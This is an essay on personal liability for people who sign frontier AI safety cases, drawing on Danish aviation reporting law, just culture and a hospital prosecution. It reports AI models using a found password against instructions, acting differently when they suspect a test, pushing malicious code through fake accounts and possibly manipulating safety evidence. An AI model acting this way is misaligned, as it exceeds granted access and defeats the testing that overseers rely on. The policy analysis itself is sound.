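# Personal Liability for People Who Sign AI Safety Cases, and Its Effect on Candour About What Is Not Understood

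## What the signatory of an AI safety case can be punished for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and military suppliers have written them for decades, and since about 2024 AI companies and governments have adopted the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The signatory is the named person who must sign the safety case or certification before a release and answer for it. Many people want signatories to risk their own money, career or liberty if the argument proves wrong. It is much less clear how that threat affects their honesty, especially about what the company does not understand about its own model.

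Suppose a signatory at an AI company has to sign a safety case by Friday. In 40 of 1,000 runs of one test, the new model found a password in a file and used it to enter a system, despite instructions to stay out. The engineers reworded the instructions slightly and ran the test again, and the behaviour disappeared, but nobody knows why. The new wording may have been clearer, or it may have enabled the model to recognise that this was a test. Every other result looks good, and the sales team has promised customers a date. The signatory has to decide whether to include the odd result in the safety case, and how to word it.

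The example is fictional, but it resembles a real case. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described searching its training process for the cause of some biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 showed during a security incident. It "could not identify a single root cause". It did find that such reasoning had become rarer across its released models, and it had a hypothesis about which changes in training explained the drop. The signatory in the example is in roughly the same position, with an improvement and a guess about its cause.

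### What goes into the document, and who approves it

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what has to be true for the system to count as safe enough, such as a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The arguments explain why the objectives hold, and the evidence, mostly test results, supports the arguments. The scope specifies the conditions, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. The developer writes the safety case, an internal or outside reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a decision. All of them assume the system is unsafe until the developer has argued otherwise.

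In principle, then, an unexplained result should count against release, but whether it does in practice depends on how the safety case argues that the system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI safety cases present a system as safe because the developer cannot find problems with it at deployment. An aircraft engine maker would point to design decisions made throughout development, with testing as only one step. They also warn of "paper safety", a safety case that only rubber-stamps a decision. Relying on a failure to find problems reduces the signatory's incentive to push for a thorough search, because "we looked and found nothing" is no weaker an argument after a less thorough one, at least until a reviewer asks how thorough it was.

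Anthropic's Risk Report is its nearest equivalent to a signed safety case. The company publishes one every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and some internal ones, so it is broader than a safety case for a single system, and it must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and give final approval. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the decision relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that the company's models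 add little to the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

Two office-holders could be the signatories under Anthropic's policy, though it uses the term approval rather than signature. OpenAI's April 2025 framework likewise left the final decision to the company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group; the details may have changed since. Anthropic promises to investigate reports that staff have broken its policy and to take "corrective action", but it names no penalty for approving a Risk Report that turns out to be wrong.

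No law in force seems to make a named individual explicitly liable for an AI safety case. California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act both allow the authorities to fine the developer, but neither creates a personal offence of signing a bad safety case. Under general law, an officer who lies to investors or to a regulator in a signed document may commit fraud whatever the document is about, and a prosecutor could try to bring that charge against someone at an AI company. But personal liability for AI signatories is mostly a proposal for now, and the best evidence about its effects comes from fields that have had something like it for longer.

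### Three things that "personal liability" can mean

People who call for personal liability may have different rules in mind, and the differences matter a lot to the signatory with the password result.

Outcome liability punishes the signatory because harm happened, whatever she said or knew. Describing the 40 runs on page one would not in itself protect her if the model later broke into a hospital's network, and she would not be punished for burying them if nothing went wrong. She is safer when harm is less likely, so she has a reason to make the engineers find the cause, to delay, or to refuse to sign. She has a reason to tell the reviewer only if she expects the reviewer to help prevent the accident. Luck also plays a large part, since two signatories who behaved identically can be punished very differently.

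Statement liability is punishment for signing something false or misleading, whether or not harm follows. If the signatory writes that the model respected its access limits in every test, she is liable from the moment she signs. She does not face this liability if she describes the 40 runs and admits that nobody can explain the fix, even if the break-in at the hospital follows.

Statement liability applies only to claims that can turn out false, which limits how much it can encourage candour. A claim that "the risk is low" can hardly turn out false. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the test results that Anthropic published with its newest models, Mowshowitz (2026) describes such risk assessments as "a function of vibes", in which the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. He tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer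 did not intend) was low. He rejected Anthropic's judgement that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy, citing an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. One of the tests in Anthropic's policy for automated research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which the policy distinguishes from a doubling of researchers' productivity. A court would have to settle how METR's estimate relates to that test before it could call the signed judgement false. Careful signatories may therefore learn to write claims that nobody can check.

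Knowledge liability means punishing the signatory for going ahead when she knew of a danger. The paragraph about the 40 runs, which protected her under statement liability, is now the prosecutor's best evidence. She can reply that she knew of an unexplained result and not of a danger, but a jury may or may not accept the distinction. If the engineers had never run the test, she would have nothing to explain. Courts limit this way of avoiding liability, for example by treating deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge, but it is harder to prove that somebody chose not to look than that she read an email.

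### Known gaps and unexamined gaps

A known gap is something about the system that the signatory knows nobody understands, such as the password result. An unexamined gap is something nobody understands that went unnoticed because nobody looked. A new test can turn an unexamined gap into a known one or close it, and whoever sets the testing budget decides how often that happens.

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic said this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Tests make up most of the evidence in an AI safety case. If a model acts differently when it believes it is being tested, good test results are a poor guide to what it does for customers.

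Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states review transcripts of its automated behaviour tests, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice it made. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of which way this awareness pushes the model's behaviour, or how far. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests because their training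 had improved or because they noticed the test.

Anthropic published all of this without any threat of personal punishment for the people who approved it. In the documentation for the earlier Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing its own increased uncertainty after the security incidents. This may mean that candour does not need liability, or that candour is easy while nobody can be punished for it, in which case a new liability rule might end it. The publications alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so we can't use them to predict what a law would do.

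It is harder to give examples of unexamined gaps, because anyone who could name one would already have started to look into it, but one can point to where they are likely to be. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, a figure Campbell covered in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). People still supervised that work, and the estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Some of the decisions behind the model a signatory vouches for therefore came out of work that no colleague led. If that work contains a subtle mistake, she does not know about it, and perhaps nobody she could ask does either.

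The figure does not show that any such mistake exists, and supervisors may well check Claude's work more closely than they check each other's. But Anthropic expects the problem to grow. Its policy describes a later stage when AI systems may do much of the research behind risk assessments, and when analysts should consider that much of the key evidence is suspect because the systems could have manipulated it.

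A signatory who wants to hide a known gap needs other people to cooperate. The engineers who ran the password test would notice if the safety case left it out, and Anthropic promises to show each unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees. But she can leave a gap unexamined just by ordering fewer tests, and she may have a respectable reason, such as cost or lack of time. So if liability does make signatories less candid, the first effect would probably be that some tests are never ordered, which is also the effect an outsider would have the most trouble seeing.

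### Just culture, and a reason to doubt that it carries over

The best-known argument that punishment discourages people from speaking up is the case for just culture, under which honest errors go unpunished but recklessness and deliberate violations are punished. The psychologist James Reason set out its standard form in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). An organisation learns about its hazards largely from staff who report their errors and near misses, and they will not do so if they are punished for it. Reason wanted everyone to know which acts would be punished. He did not want a general amnesty, which colleagues of a reckless worker would find absurd. One test is whether another person with the same training might well have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, blame is probably inappropriate.

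European aviation has adopted much of this. EUROCONTROL coordinates Europe's air traffic management, and the definition in its magazine issue *HindSight 35* (2023) protects "front-line operators and others" for actions in keeping with their experience and training. It does not cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. In a foreword to the same issue, ROMATSA, Romania's air traffic service, says that staff learn whether to trust the system by watching how the organisation assigns accountability for what they disclose. One prosecution that looks unfair could therefore make staff doubt much of what they have been promised in writing.

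The worry is that if a court can ruin an AI signatory for an honest mistake, she will leave out the 40 runs, or not order the test next time. It is less clear whether Reason would class signing with an unexplained result in hand as honest error or recklessness. His question is whether another competent signatory would have signed, and in an industry that regularly releases models with unexplained behaviour, the answer will nearly always be yes. The question works well in trades with a settled standard of good practice, but frontier AI does not have one yet, so it could excuse almost anything that the other companies also do.

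A more basic reason to doubt that immunity would make signatories candid is that the evidence for just culture, including the Danish aviation reports and the hospital studies, comes from front-line staff who report their own slips. An air traffic controller who has let two aircraft come too close gains little from silence except avoiding punishment and embarrassment, so removing the punishment removes most of the obstacle to reporting. The signatory of a safety case is arguing for an approval that she or her employer wants. Even with immunity, the launch date, the revenue and perhaps her own bonus would still give her reasons to stay silent. A frank paragraph from her could also stop a release that has not happened yet, whereas the controller is reporting a slip that is already over.

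This is a reason not to apply the aviation lesson directly, either for or against punishment. Immunity might leave the signatory as quiet as before. The threat of punishment for false statements might be her only incentive to speak, while the threat of punishment for what she knew might give her another reason to stay quiet. EUROCONTROL's Just Culture Manifesto addresses people in all roles, including managers, and its supporters may be right that fear silences managers too. But a manager admitting a slip is in a different position from one asking for permission to launch, and reports from control towers and hospital wards provide little evidence about the second.

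## Denmark's aviation law: reports before and after immunity

In the autumn of 1997, Danish journalists used freedom of information law to obtain safety reports that pilots at one airline had filed with the civil aviation authority. The airlines protested, and reports from pilots at Danish airlines fell from 356 in 1996 to 205 in 1997, 179 in 1998 and 139 in 1999, according to *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2000), a government bill to amend the aviation act, published in the parliamentary record, Folketingstidende.

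The authority attributed the fall solely to pilots' fear that it would have to hand over their reports too, not to flying suddenly becoming safer. That fear probably explains most of the fall, but the dates don't fit perfectly. At the 1996 rate, pilots would have filed about 237 reports by the end of August 1997, before the journalists got anything, yet the total for the whole year was only 205. Perhaps reporting was already falling, or reports usually bunch in the later months, or pilots heard about the request in advance. The bill cites no survey of pilots that could settle the question.

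Pilots held back, and so did the accident investigation board. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors, the board stopped giving the authority supplementary information.

Denmark introduced no new punishment in 1997, so the fall in reports is evidence about the effect of publicity more than that of liability. The two effects can't be completely separated, because nothing protected the old reports from prosecutors either, and a pilot may have worried that a newspaper story would lead to prosecution.

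Naviair, the company that employs Denmark's air traffic controllers, explains in EUROCONTROL's *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006) why they left incidents unreported. Danish authorities had prosecuted controllers over losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, and controllers faced fines or the suspension of their licences. In 2000 an interviewer on national television asked the chair of the controllers' association why Sweden, with about the same amount of civil air traffic, had so many more reports. She said her colleagues did not report losses of separation because they feared punishment and exposure. A parliamentary committee then asked the association to explain its case, and in May 2001 parliament passed the new law unanimously.

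### How the law works

The law created a duty of candour, a legal duty to disclose relevant information unasked. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports had to report errors and malfunctions that could affect flight safety, or risk a fine or up to four months in prison. In return, the law offered a safe harbour, a legal promise that a qualifying disclosure reduces or removes punishment. Nobody could prosecute reporters under aviation law for what they had reported. The law also imposed a use restriction, a limit on what others may do with a disclosure. The authority could analyse the reports for safety purposes and publish anonymised results, but officials or outside experts who disclosed a report committed an offence, and the reports were exempt from freedom of information law.

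According to the bill's notes, the government thought that punishing people for not reporting would fail on its own, because often only the pilot knows that she misjudged her fuel or flew at the wrong height. The authority would almost never catch her for not reporting it. If the threat of punishment were the only incentive, people would report mainly the events that they expected somebody else to report anyway.

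The safe harbour covers only those who report for themselves. If a pilot reports that a controller let two aircraft come too close, the controller is protected only if she reports it too. She doesn't have to be first, since everyone who files on time gets the same protection.

The government also considered anonymous reports, which would have let the public keep its access. It rejected them because Danish aviation is so small that hiding a pilot's identity would also mean deleting the aircraft type, route number and airports. Investigators would then have little to analyse and no one to contact with questions.

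The immunity does not cover accidents, or incidents that created a concrete danger of one, which go to the accident investigators under separate rules. It also does not cover flying drunk, flying without a licence or a valid airworthiness certificate, unlicensed commercial flights, or breaches of noise rules. An employer may also have to act on what it learns. According to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in the online aviation safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary, this can mean retraining a controller or withdrawing her certification, but never as a punishment.

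The sources disagree about gross negligence. Naviair and SKYbrary both say the immunity does not cover it, while the notes to the original bill extend the immunity even to intentional acts, provided that no accident or dangerous incident followed. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart*, a draft amendment from the 2019–20 parliamentary session, describes the existing law the same way. The legal documents are the better guide to what a prosecutor could do. Naviair may be describing its own practice, under which investigators give management a reporter's name in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubtful competence.

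This bargain is a poor precedent for people who sign AI safety cases, partly because Denmark gave up so little. The bill predicted fines of 1,500 to 3,000 kroner, a few hundred dollars at most, for most of the offences it excused, and many of the events would have led to no case at all. Forgiving somebody whose signature released a dangerous model would be a much bigger concession.

The immunity also depends on the outcome, and therefore on luck. A controller who lets two aircraft come too close can report it safely if they were never in real danger, but not if they were, even though she may have made the same mistake. A similar rule for AI would protect the signatory who reported the 40 unexplained runs only until the break-in at the hospital. She would have a good reason to report early, but she would know that the protection would end when she needed it most.

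### What happened to the reports

The new system opened on 15 August 2001, and controllers sent Naviair 20 reports in the first 24 hours, compared with 15 in the whole previous year. After twelve months the total was 980, but Naviair warns against comparing the two years because reporting had become mandatory for many kinds of event.

The national figures also rose. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, puts the increase in flight reports at more than 75%. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, about 69% of them on flight operations and 24% on air traffic control. By 27 March 2007 it had received 20,722 in total, or about 3,700 a year, so reporting jumped when the law came in and stayed roughly level until then. By 2019 it was receiving about 10,000 a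 year. The ministry credited the immunity, but also said that the duty to report had spread to new areas.

These numbers don't fit together into one curve that falls after 1997 and recovers after 2001. About 69% of 3,617 is roughly 2,500 flight reports, which is seven times the 356 from 1996 and 18 times the 139 from 1999. Neither is close to a 75% increase, so the 2003 paper must have used a different baseline, which it does not state. Reporting clearly rose a lot, but these figures don't show how much of the rise made up for the earlier fall.

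Losses of separation provide a cleaner comparison, because controllers already had to report them before 2001 and these were the events that had got controllers into trouble. Naviair received about 15 reports of them a year before the change, and 40 to 50 a year two years after it. If losses of separation had not become more common in the meantime, controllers had previously reported perhaps a third of those they could have, despite the duty to report. This is the best evidence in the Danish case that fear was suppressing information about known events.

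Even so, the Danish case does not isolate the effect of immunity, because confidentiality took effect on the same day. Naviair's management also wrote to every controller in support of the system, and investigators held briefings at which controllers asked whether they could trust it. The law made it riskier for controllers not to report, because the pilots involved now had to report too, and a controller who stayed silent would be the only one without protection. Some of the extra reports may have come from controllers who felt safer, and some from controllers who expected the pilot to report the incident. These explanations suggest different rules for AI. If the second matters more, a signatory will disclose more when the engineers who ran the test must also report it, whatever her own liability.

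A higher count also does not mean that flying became safer. In autumn 2002 the authority began a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. In private aviation it recorded 23 of them in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. Christensen calls this a gradual improvement, and it may well be, but the jump to 52 came just after the campaign began, probably because pilots had learned to recognise and report incursions. The later fall could mean that there were fewer incursions or that pilots were less keen to report them, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone. Naviair also noted that a company that encourages its staff to report will at first look less safe than one that does not.

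These counts also include only what somebody noticed. The Danish law gave people a reason to report known gaps between what should have happened and what did, but it did not oblige anyone to look for unnoticed ones, so its results are weak evidence of whether immunity would make an AI company order more tests.

### Narrower promises in the United States and the European Union

The United States had started much earlier, after a disaster that a shared report might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped, but United had warned only its own pilots. The voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. NASA runs it so that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), does not normally learn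 who filed a report.

The American promise is more limited than the Danish one. The FAA may not use a report against its author unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still enter the violation on the pilot's record, but it waives any fine or licence suspension. To qualify, the pilot must have broken the rule inadvertently, filed within ten days, and gone five years without another violation, and the incident must not show that she was unfit to fly. Reporting is voluntary and works rather like insurance, so it appeals most to a pilot who suspects that a controller saw what happened.

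In November 2015 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) replaced most of Denmark's own system, whose rules now survive only in the Faroe Islands and Greenland. It requires both compulsory and voluntary reporting channels. It was introduced partly because, as the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) recalls, individuals were afraid of the consequences of reporting under the earlier EU rules. Some governments also held back data from the shared European database because they thought others might use it to compare countries' safety records, including for marketing. Governments faced no threat of prosecution, so this is another case in which the fear of looking bad was enough to discourage disclosure. An AI company with competitors may have the same fear.

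Denmark's 2001 law gave reporters immunity however blameworthy they were, but it did not cover accidents or dangerous incidents. EU law can grant immunity even for an accident, but only if the offence was negligent rather than intentional and the authorities know about it solely because of the report.

This change created a problem that Folketinget's draft amendment tried to solve. The European Convention on Human Rights limits how far a state can force people to incriminate themselves. Under the 2001 law this hardly mattered, because people who had to report could not be punished for what they reported. Once the immunity excludes intentional violations, a duty to report them forces violators to confess to something they can be punished for. The draft therefore proposed that nobody should be punished for failing to report their own intentional act. That would leave deliberate violators with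 no legal reason to report themselves. A law that requires AI signatories to disclose everything and also punishes them for what they disclose may meet the same difficulty, at least in Europe and where the punishment is criminal.

### Pilots who trust the system and still do not report

Pilots in Europe do not report everything, even with legal protection. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* compares an online survey of 539 pilots based in Europe with an earlier one of pilots based in Australia, where the law did not define just culture in the same way. Among the Europeans, 84% trusted their airline's just culture, against 57% of the Australians. However, 33% of the Europeans said that they had failed to report safety information or had under-reported it, against 53% of the Australians.

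The comparison favours Europe, but it does not show that the law caused the difference. The two groups answered at different times and work for different airlines, and pilots who volunteer for a survey about reporting may not be typical.

Among the European pilots, 16% did not say that they trusted their airline, yet 33% had held something back. Even if all of that 16% had under-reported, at least 17% of the pilots said they trusted their airline and still did not report everything. Fear of punishment therefore can't be the whole explanation, though some of these pilots may have been remembering a time before they trusted their airline.

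More recent work points to other reasons. Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed 13 captains at European airlines for their bachelor's thesis, *Just Culture, a misunderstood "success"?* The captains were generally positive about just culture, but Bjørn and Grønlykke conclude that its potential for reporting remains unrealised and that airlines should teach pilots what the concept means. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common the problem is.

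The safety specialists interviewed for *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026) put more weight on whether anything happens after a report. Antonio Cortés, a human factors consultant, thinks people's belief that a report will lead to action often outweighs every other influence. John Goglia, a former member of the US accident investigation board, finds confidentiality less important than organisations assume, because colleagues can usually guess who wrote a report. His view can still fit the Danish experience, because a pilot may not mind her colleagues knowing about a mistake but mind very much if she reads about it in a newspaper.

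These are experienced people's opinions, not measurements, but if they are right, the same motive could discourage candour in an AI company, where acting on a report may mean stopping the launch.

### Who decides what counts as reckless

The main objection to just culture concerns the line between honest error and recklessness. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argued in *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?* (2009) that recklessness is a judgement people make about an act, rather than a property investigators simply find in it. People can describe the same event as a crime, a gap in training or the result of a badly designed procedure, and the description that prevails depends on who has the power to impose it. On this view, defining the line more carefully does little to help, because a manager or prosecutor will still apply the definition afterwards, knowing how things turned out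 and often with an interest in the answer.

*Are Errors in Air Traffic Control*, a Lund University thesis, offers some support for this. It found that, to maintain trust within the group, controllers treat technical errors as less serious than moral breaches. It also found that how someone judges an unexpected outcome depends on that person's goals.

James Reason had in effect answered this worry before Dekker's article appeared. In his foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the international aviation safety network GAIN, he accepts that a grey area will always remain and wants organisations to negotiate the line in advance. He reports that aviation organisations which had tried this judged only around 10% of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable. Most people could therefore report without fear of sanction, even if a few cases remained in dispute.

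The 10% figure suggests that the problem doesn't arise often, but it doesn't really answer Dekker, because the organisations produced it by making the judgements he distrusts. A controller deciding whether to file a report also doesn't know which group she will end up in. New Zealand's aviation authority had this difficulty. According to the same guide, it chose to punish only recklessness, but carelessness was still an offence, and the authority believed this was why many people thought twice before reporting. They had to rely on its director continuing to be lenient.

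The Danish law of 2001 largely avoided the dispute because protection did not depend on whether the reporter had been reckless. A pilot was protected if the event was on the list, she had filed on time, there had been no accident or dangerous incident, and none of the fixed exceptions, such as drink, applied. The first two conditions are easy to check, and most of the rest leave a hostile manager little room to argue. Somebody who broke a rule on purpose could escape punishment by reporting it, but the government accepted this because the events were minor and it could remove items from the list if people abused the scheme. The European rule gives deliberate violators less protection, but somebody must again decide what the reporter intended.

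An AI signatory would find that decision harder, because frontier AI has no settled standard of good practice, and she would have to guess the regulator's answer before deciding what to write. Under a Danish-style rule, she could look up most of what she needs to know: whether she disclosed the result, to whom, and by what date.

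## Hospitals: fear of punishment and the reporting of errors

American hospitals have no equivalent of Denmark's 2001 law, and a nurse who reports her own mistake can still face prosecution for it. The best-known example is RaDonda Vaught, who worked at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee.

On 26 December 2017 a doctor there prescribed the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into a computerised medicine cabinet, but the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. When she couldn't find the drug, she switched the cabinet to override mode, searched again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She read the mixing instructions on the vial without checking the name again, gave the injection and left. Murphey lay unmonitored for perhaps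 half an hour before staff noticed that she was unresponsive, and she died the next day.

A second nurse found the vial and asked Vaught about it. Vaught told the doctors at once that she had given the wrong drug, and she filed a report in the hospital's own system that afternoon. She was honest, but a colleague already had the vial, so this is not quite a case of someone revealing an error she could have kept secret.

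The hospital fired RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, eight days after her fatal drug error. In October 2018 the state health department wrote to her that the matter "did not merit further action", according to the timeline in Human Factors 101's *Is human error a crime?* (2022). But prosecutors later charged her with reckless homicide, and she lost her nursing licence. EBSCO's *RaDonda Vaught homicide case* reports that a jury acquitted her of that charge in March 2022 but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She faced up to eight years in prison. The judge gave her three years' probation, after which the court would expunge the conviction, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*.

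The homicide conviction was partly outcome liability, since the same mix-up would not have been homicide if Murphey had survived. It was not knowledge liability, because criminal negligence means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. A just culture policy might not have protected the nurse, since many such policies exclude gross negligence and prosecutors said she had missed several warning signs, such as vecuronium being a powder while Versed is a liquid. Denmark's immunity would not have applied to a fatal accident.

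### What the hospital told outsiders

Vaught told her superiors what she had done, but people outside the hospital learned much less. A Vanderbilt doctor reported the death to the county medical examiner and attributed it to bleeding in the brain. An official in the examiner's office recalled the doctor saying that there might have been a medication error but that this was "hearsay", so the office declined to investigate. The doctor could not remember whether they had discussed the error, according to WBIR's *Vanderbilt didn't tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say*. Vanderbilt replied that it had reported the death promptly, in good faith and based on what it could confirm at the time.

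The hospital did not report the death to the state health department. Its risk managers thought the rules did not require them to, but federal inspectors, who came only in the autumn of 2018 after an anonymous complaint, disagreed. According to Fortune (2022), the hospital settled with the family on terms that barred them from speaking about the case. In a statement carried in Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018), the hospital said it had reviewed the event when it happened and identified how the error occurred. The federal government threatened to stop the hospital's Medicare payments, then accepted its plan to prevent similar errors, and prosecutors charged only the nurse.

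The person who signs an AI safety case has more in common with whoever spoke for the hospital than with Vaught. Both describe a problem to an outsider whose decision affects their employer, and both can choose how much to include. One Vanderbilt official told the inspectors that the dose was so small that "we can't say it contributed" to the death. The official may have believed this, but the uncertainty was a reason to tell the medical examiner more, since his job was to settle such questions. A signatory could similarly argue that the 40 unexplained runs don't belong in the safety case because nobody knows whether they indicate a danger.

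### Did the verdict make nurses report less?

Many people expected that hospital staff would report fewer mistakes because of the case. The American Nurses Association warned of a "chilling effect", and Linda Aiken, a professor of nursing and sociology, told Advisory Board (2022) that everybody agreed it would dampen the reporting of errors and near misses. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which collects and analyses reports of medication errors, made a similar objection in *Criminalization of human error and a guilty verdict*.

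No published study seems to have compared the number of error reports, or the same nurses' willingness to report errors, before and after the verdict. *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It is based on interviews with eight nurses at one teaching hospital between May and July 2022, after the conviction. All eight thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses report errors. Some said managers had disciplined them, or threatened to, over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet.

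That last detail is probably more informative than the predictions, because it describes something that had already happened to them, and it had nothing to do with a criminal court. But eight volunteers, some recruited through other participants, can't show how common the experience is, and there were no earlier interviews to compare with theirs.

The nurses were more specific about how they would change their clinical work. Some would no longer accept spoken orders from doctors, even if waiting for a written one delayed treatment. Prosecutors had cited Vaught's use of the override function as evidence of recklessness, and a travel nurse told KFF Health News that she would stop using the function for almost everything. If these nurses did as they said, the verdict discouraged the acts that had looked bad in court. An AI signatory who watched a colleague's trial might become similarly wary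 of whatever the prosecution had relied on, which could be an alarming test result.

The little evidence on actual reports points the other way. A year after the conviction, Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?* asked four health systems what had changed. Two of them, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic, said that staff were reporting more errors, but neither gave a count. Hackensack had linked its reporting form to its patient records, had begun rewarding staff for catching problems early, and was recovering from a pandemic that had left staff little time for forms. Cleveland Clinic credited its just culture policy, among other things. Hospitals where reporting had fallen may also have been less willing to talk to a journalist. The verdict may therefore have kept reporting lower than it would otherwise have been, but it did not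 cause a collapse at these two systems.

National surveys don't settle the question. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (2022) reports that in 2021, before the trial, more than 45% of 191,977 staff at 320 American hospitals felt that their mistakes were held against them, and more than 59% worried that their mistakes were kept in their personnel files. AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores* reports that in the 2024 edition, 64% of respondents said that staff who make mistakes are treated fairly and that the emphasis is on learning. These figures don't show an improvement, because the questions were different. The 2021 answers do show that fear was already widespread before Vaught's trial.

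A better test may be possible in Kentucky, which borders Tennessee. In March 2024, Kentucky gave health workers immunity from criminal liability for unintentional errors. Researchers could compare error reports from hospitals in Kentucky and neighbouring states before and after that date. This would still be a weak test of the effect of liability, because prosecutions were already very rare.

### The reasons staff give for not reporting

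Researchers have much more evidence on why hospital staff say they keep quiet. *Common Barriers to Reporting Medical Errors* (Aljabari and Kadhim, 2021) reviewed 30 studies published since 2000. Fear of consequences was a significant barrier in 19 of them (63%), while lack of feedback and the working climate each appeared in eight (27%).

The 63% is a share of studies, so it doesn't mean that 63% of unreported errors were due to fear. The "consequences" people feared were most often blame, by a wide margin, but also included losing their job, looking incompetent, losing colleagues' respect, facing an angry family and legal trouble. A law that removed only the legal trouble would leave most of these consequences in place.

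The differences between countries are also evidence against equating "fear" with liability. The United States is known for its malpractice lawsuits, yet fear was a leading barrier in only three of the eight American studies, compared with 16 of the 22 from elsewhere. The working climate came up more often, in five of the eight American studies, although two of those five each analysed national data on 5,339 pharmacists, so the review may have counted the same data twice. Eight studies of different staff in different hospitals are limited evidence, but if lawsuits were the main reason people kept quiet, one would expect fear to be a leading barrier more often in the American studies than in the others.

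Other reviews also identify fear as a factor in reporting. *Factors influencing patient safety incident reporting in African healthcare organisations* (Fekadu, Tobiano and colleagues, 2025) covers 51 studies of 15,089 health workers and lists five themes: fear of reprisal, attitudes to reporting, knowledge of what to report, reporting systems and support from managers. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (2025), a review of 16 papers, describes fear and a culture of blame.

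Hamed and Konstantinidis, in *Barriers to Incident Reporting among Nurses*, found 921 records, 422 of them duplicates, and kept five. They included only studies that used interviews or group discussions with nurses. Fear of negative consequences was again the most cited barrier. But all five studies came from Asia, two of them from Iran, and Aljabari and Kadhim found fear more prevalent in East Asia and the Middle East than in the United States. These reviews also searched some of the same databases, so their agreement is not entirely independent.

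All of this evidence is self-reported. A nurse who did not report an error because she was tired, or because she thought it trivial, may find it more comfortable to tell a researcher that management punishes people. Another may be too afraid to admit that she is afraid. Those with most to hide may not reply, and response rates in the surveys that Aljabari and Kadhim reviewed ran from 16% to 88%. Even a nurse who answers honestly can only say what she thinks stopped her, and she might still not report errors if the fear went away. In the European survey of pilots, many who trusted their employer still held something back.

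### Counting the reports instead

A few studies count reports, which avoids some of these problems. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* (Okafor, Doshi and colleagues, 2015) describes an online form for the emergency departments of two American teaching hospitals. Staff reported 81 incidents in 2009, the form's first year, and 561 in 2012, a rise from 0.07% to 0.44% of all visits. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone's legal position had changed.

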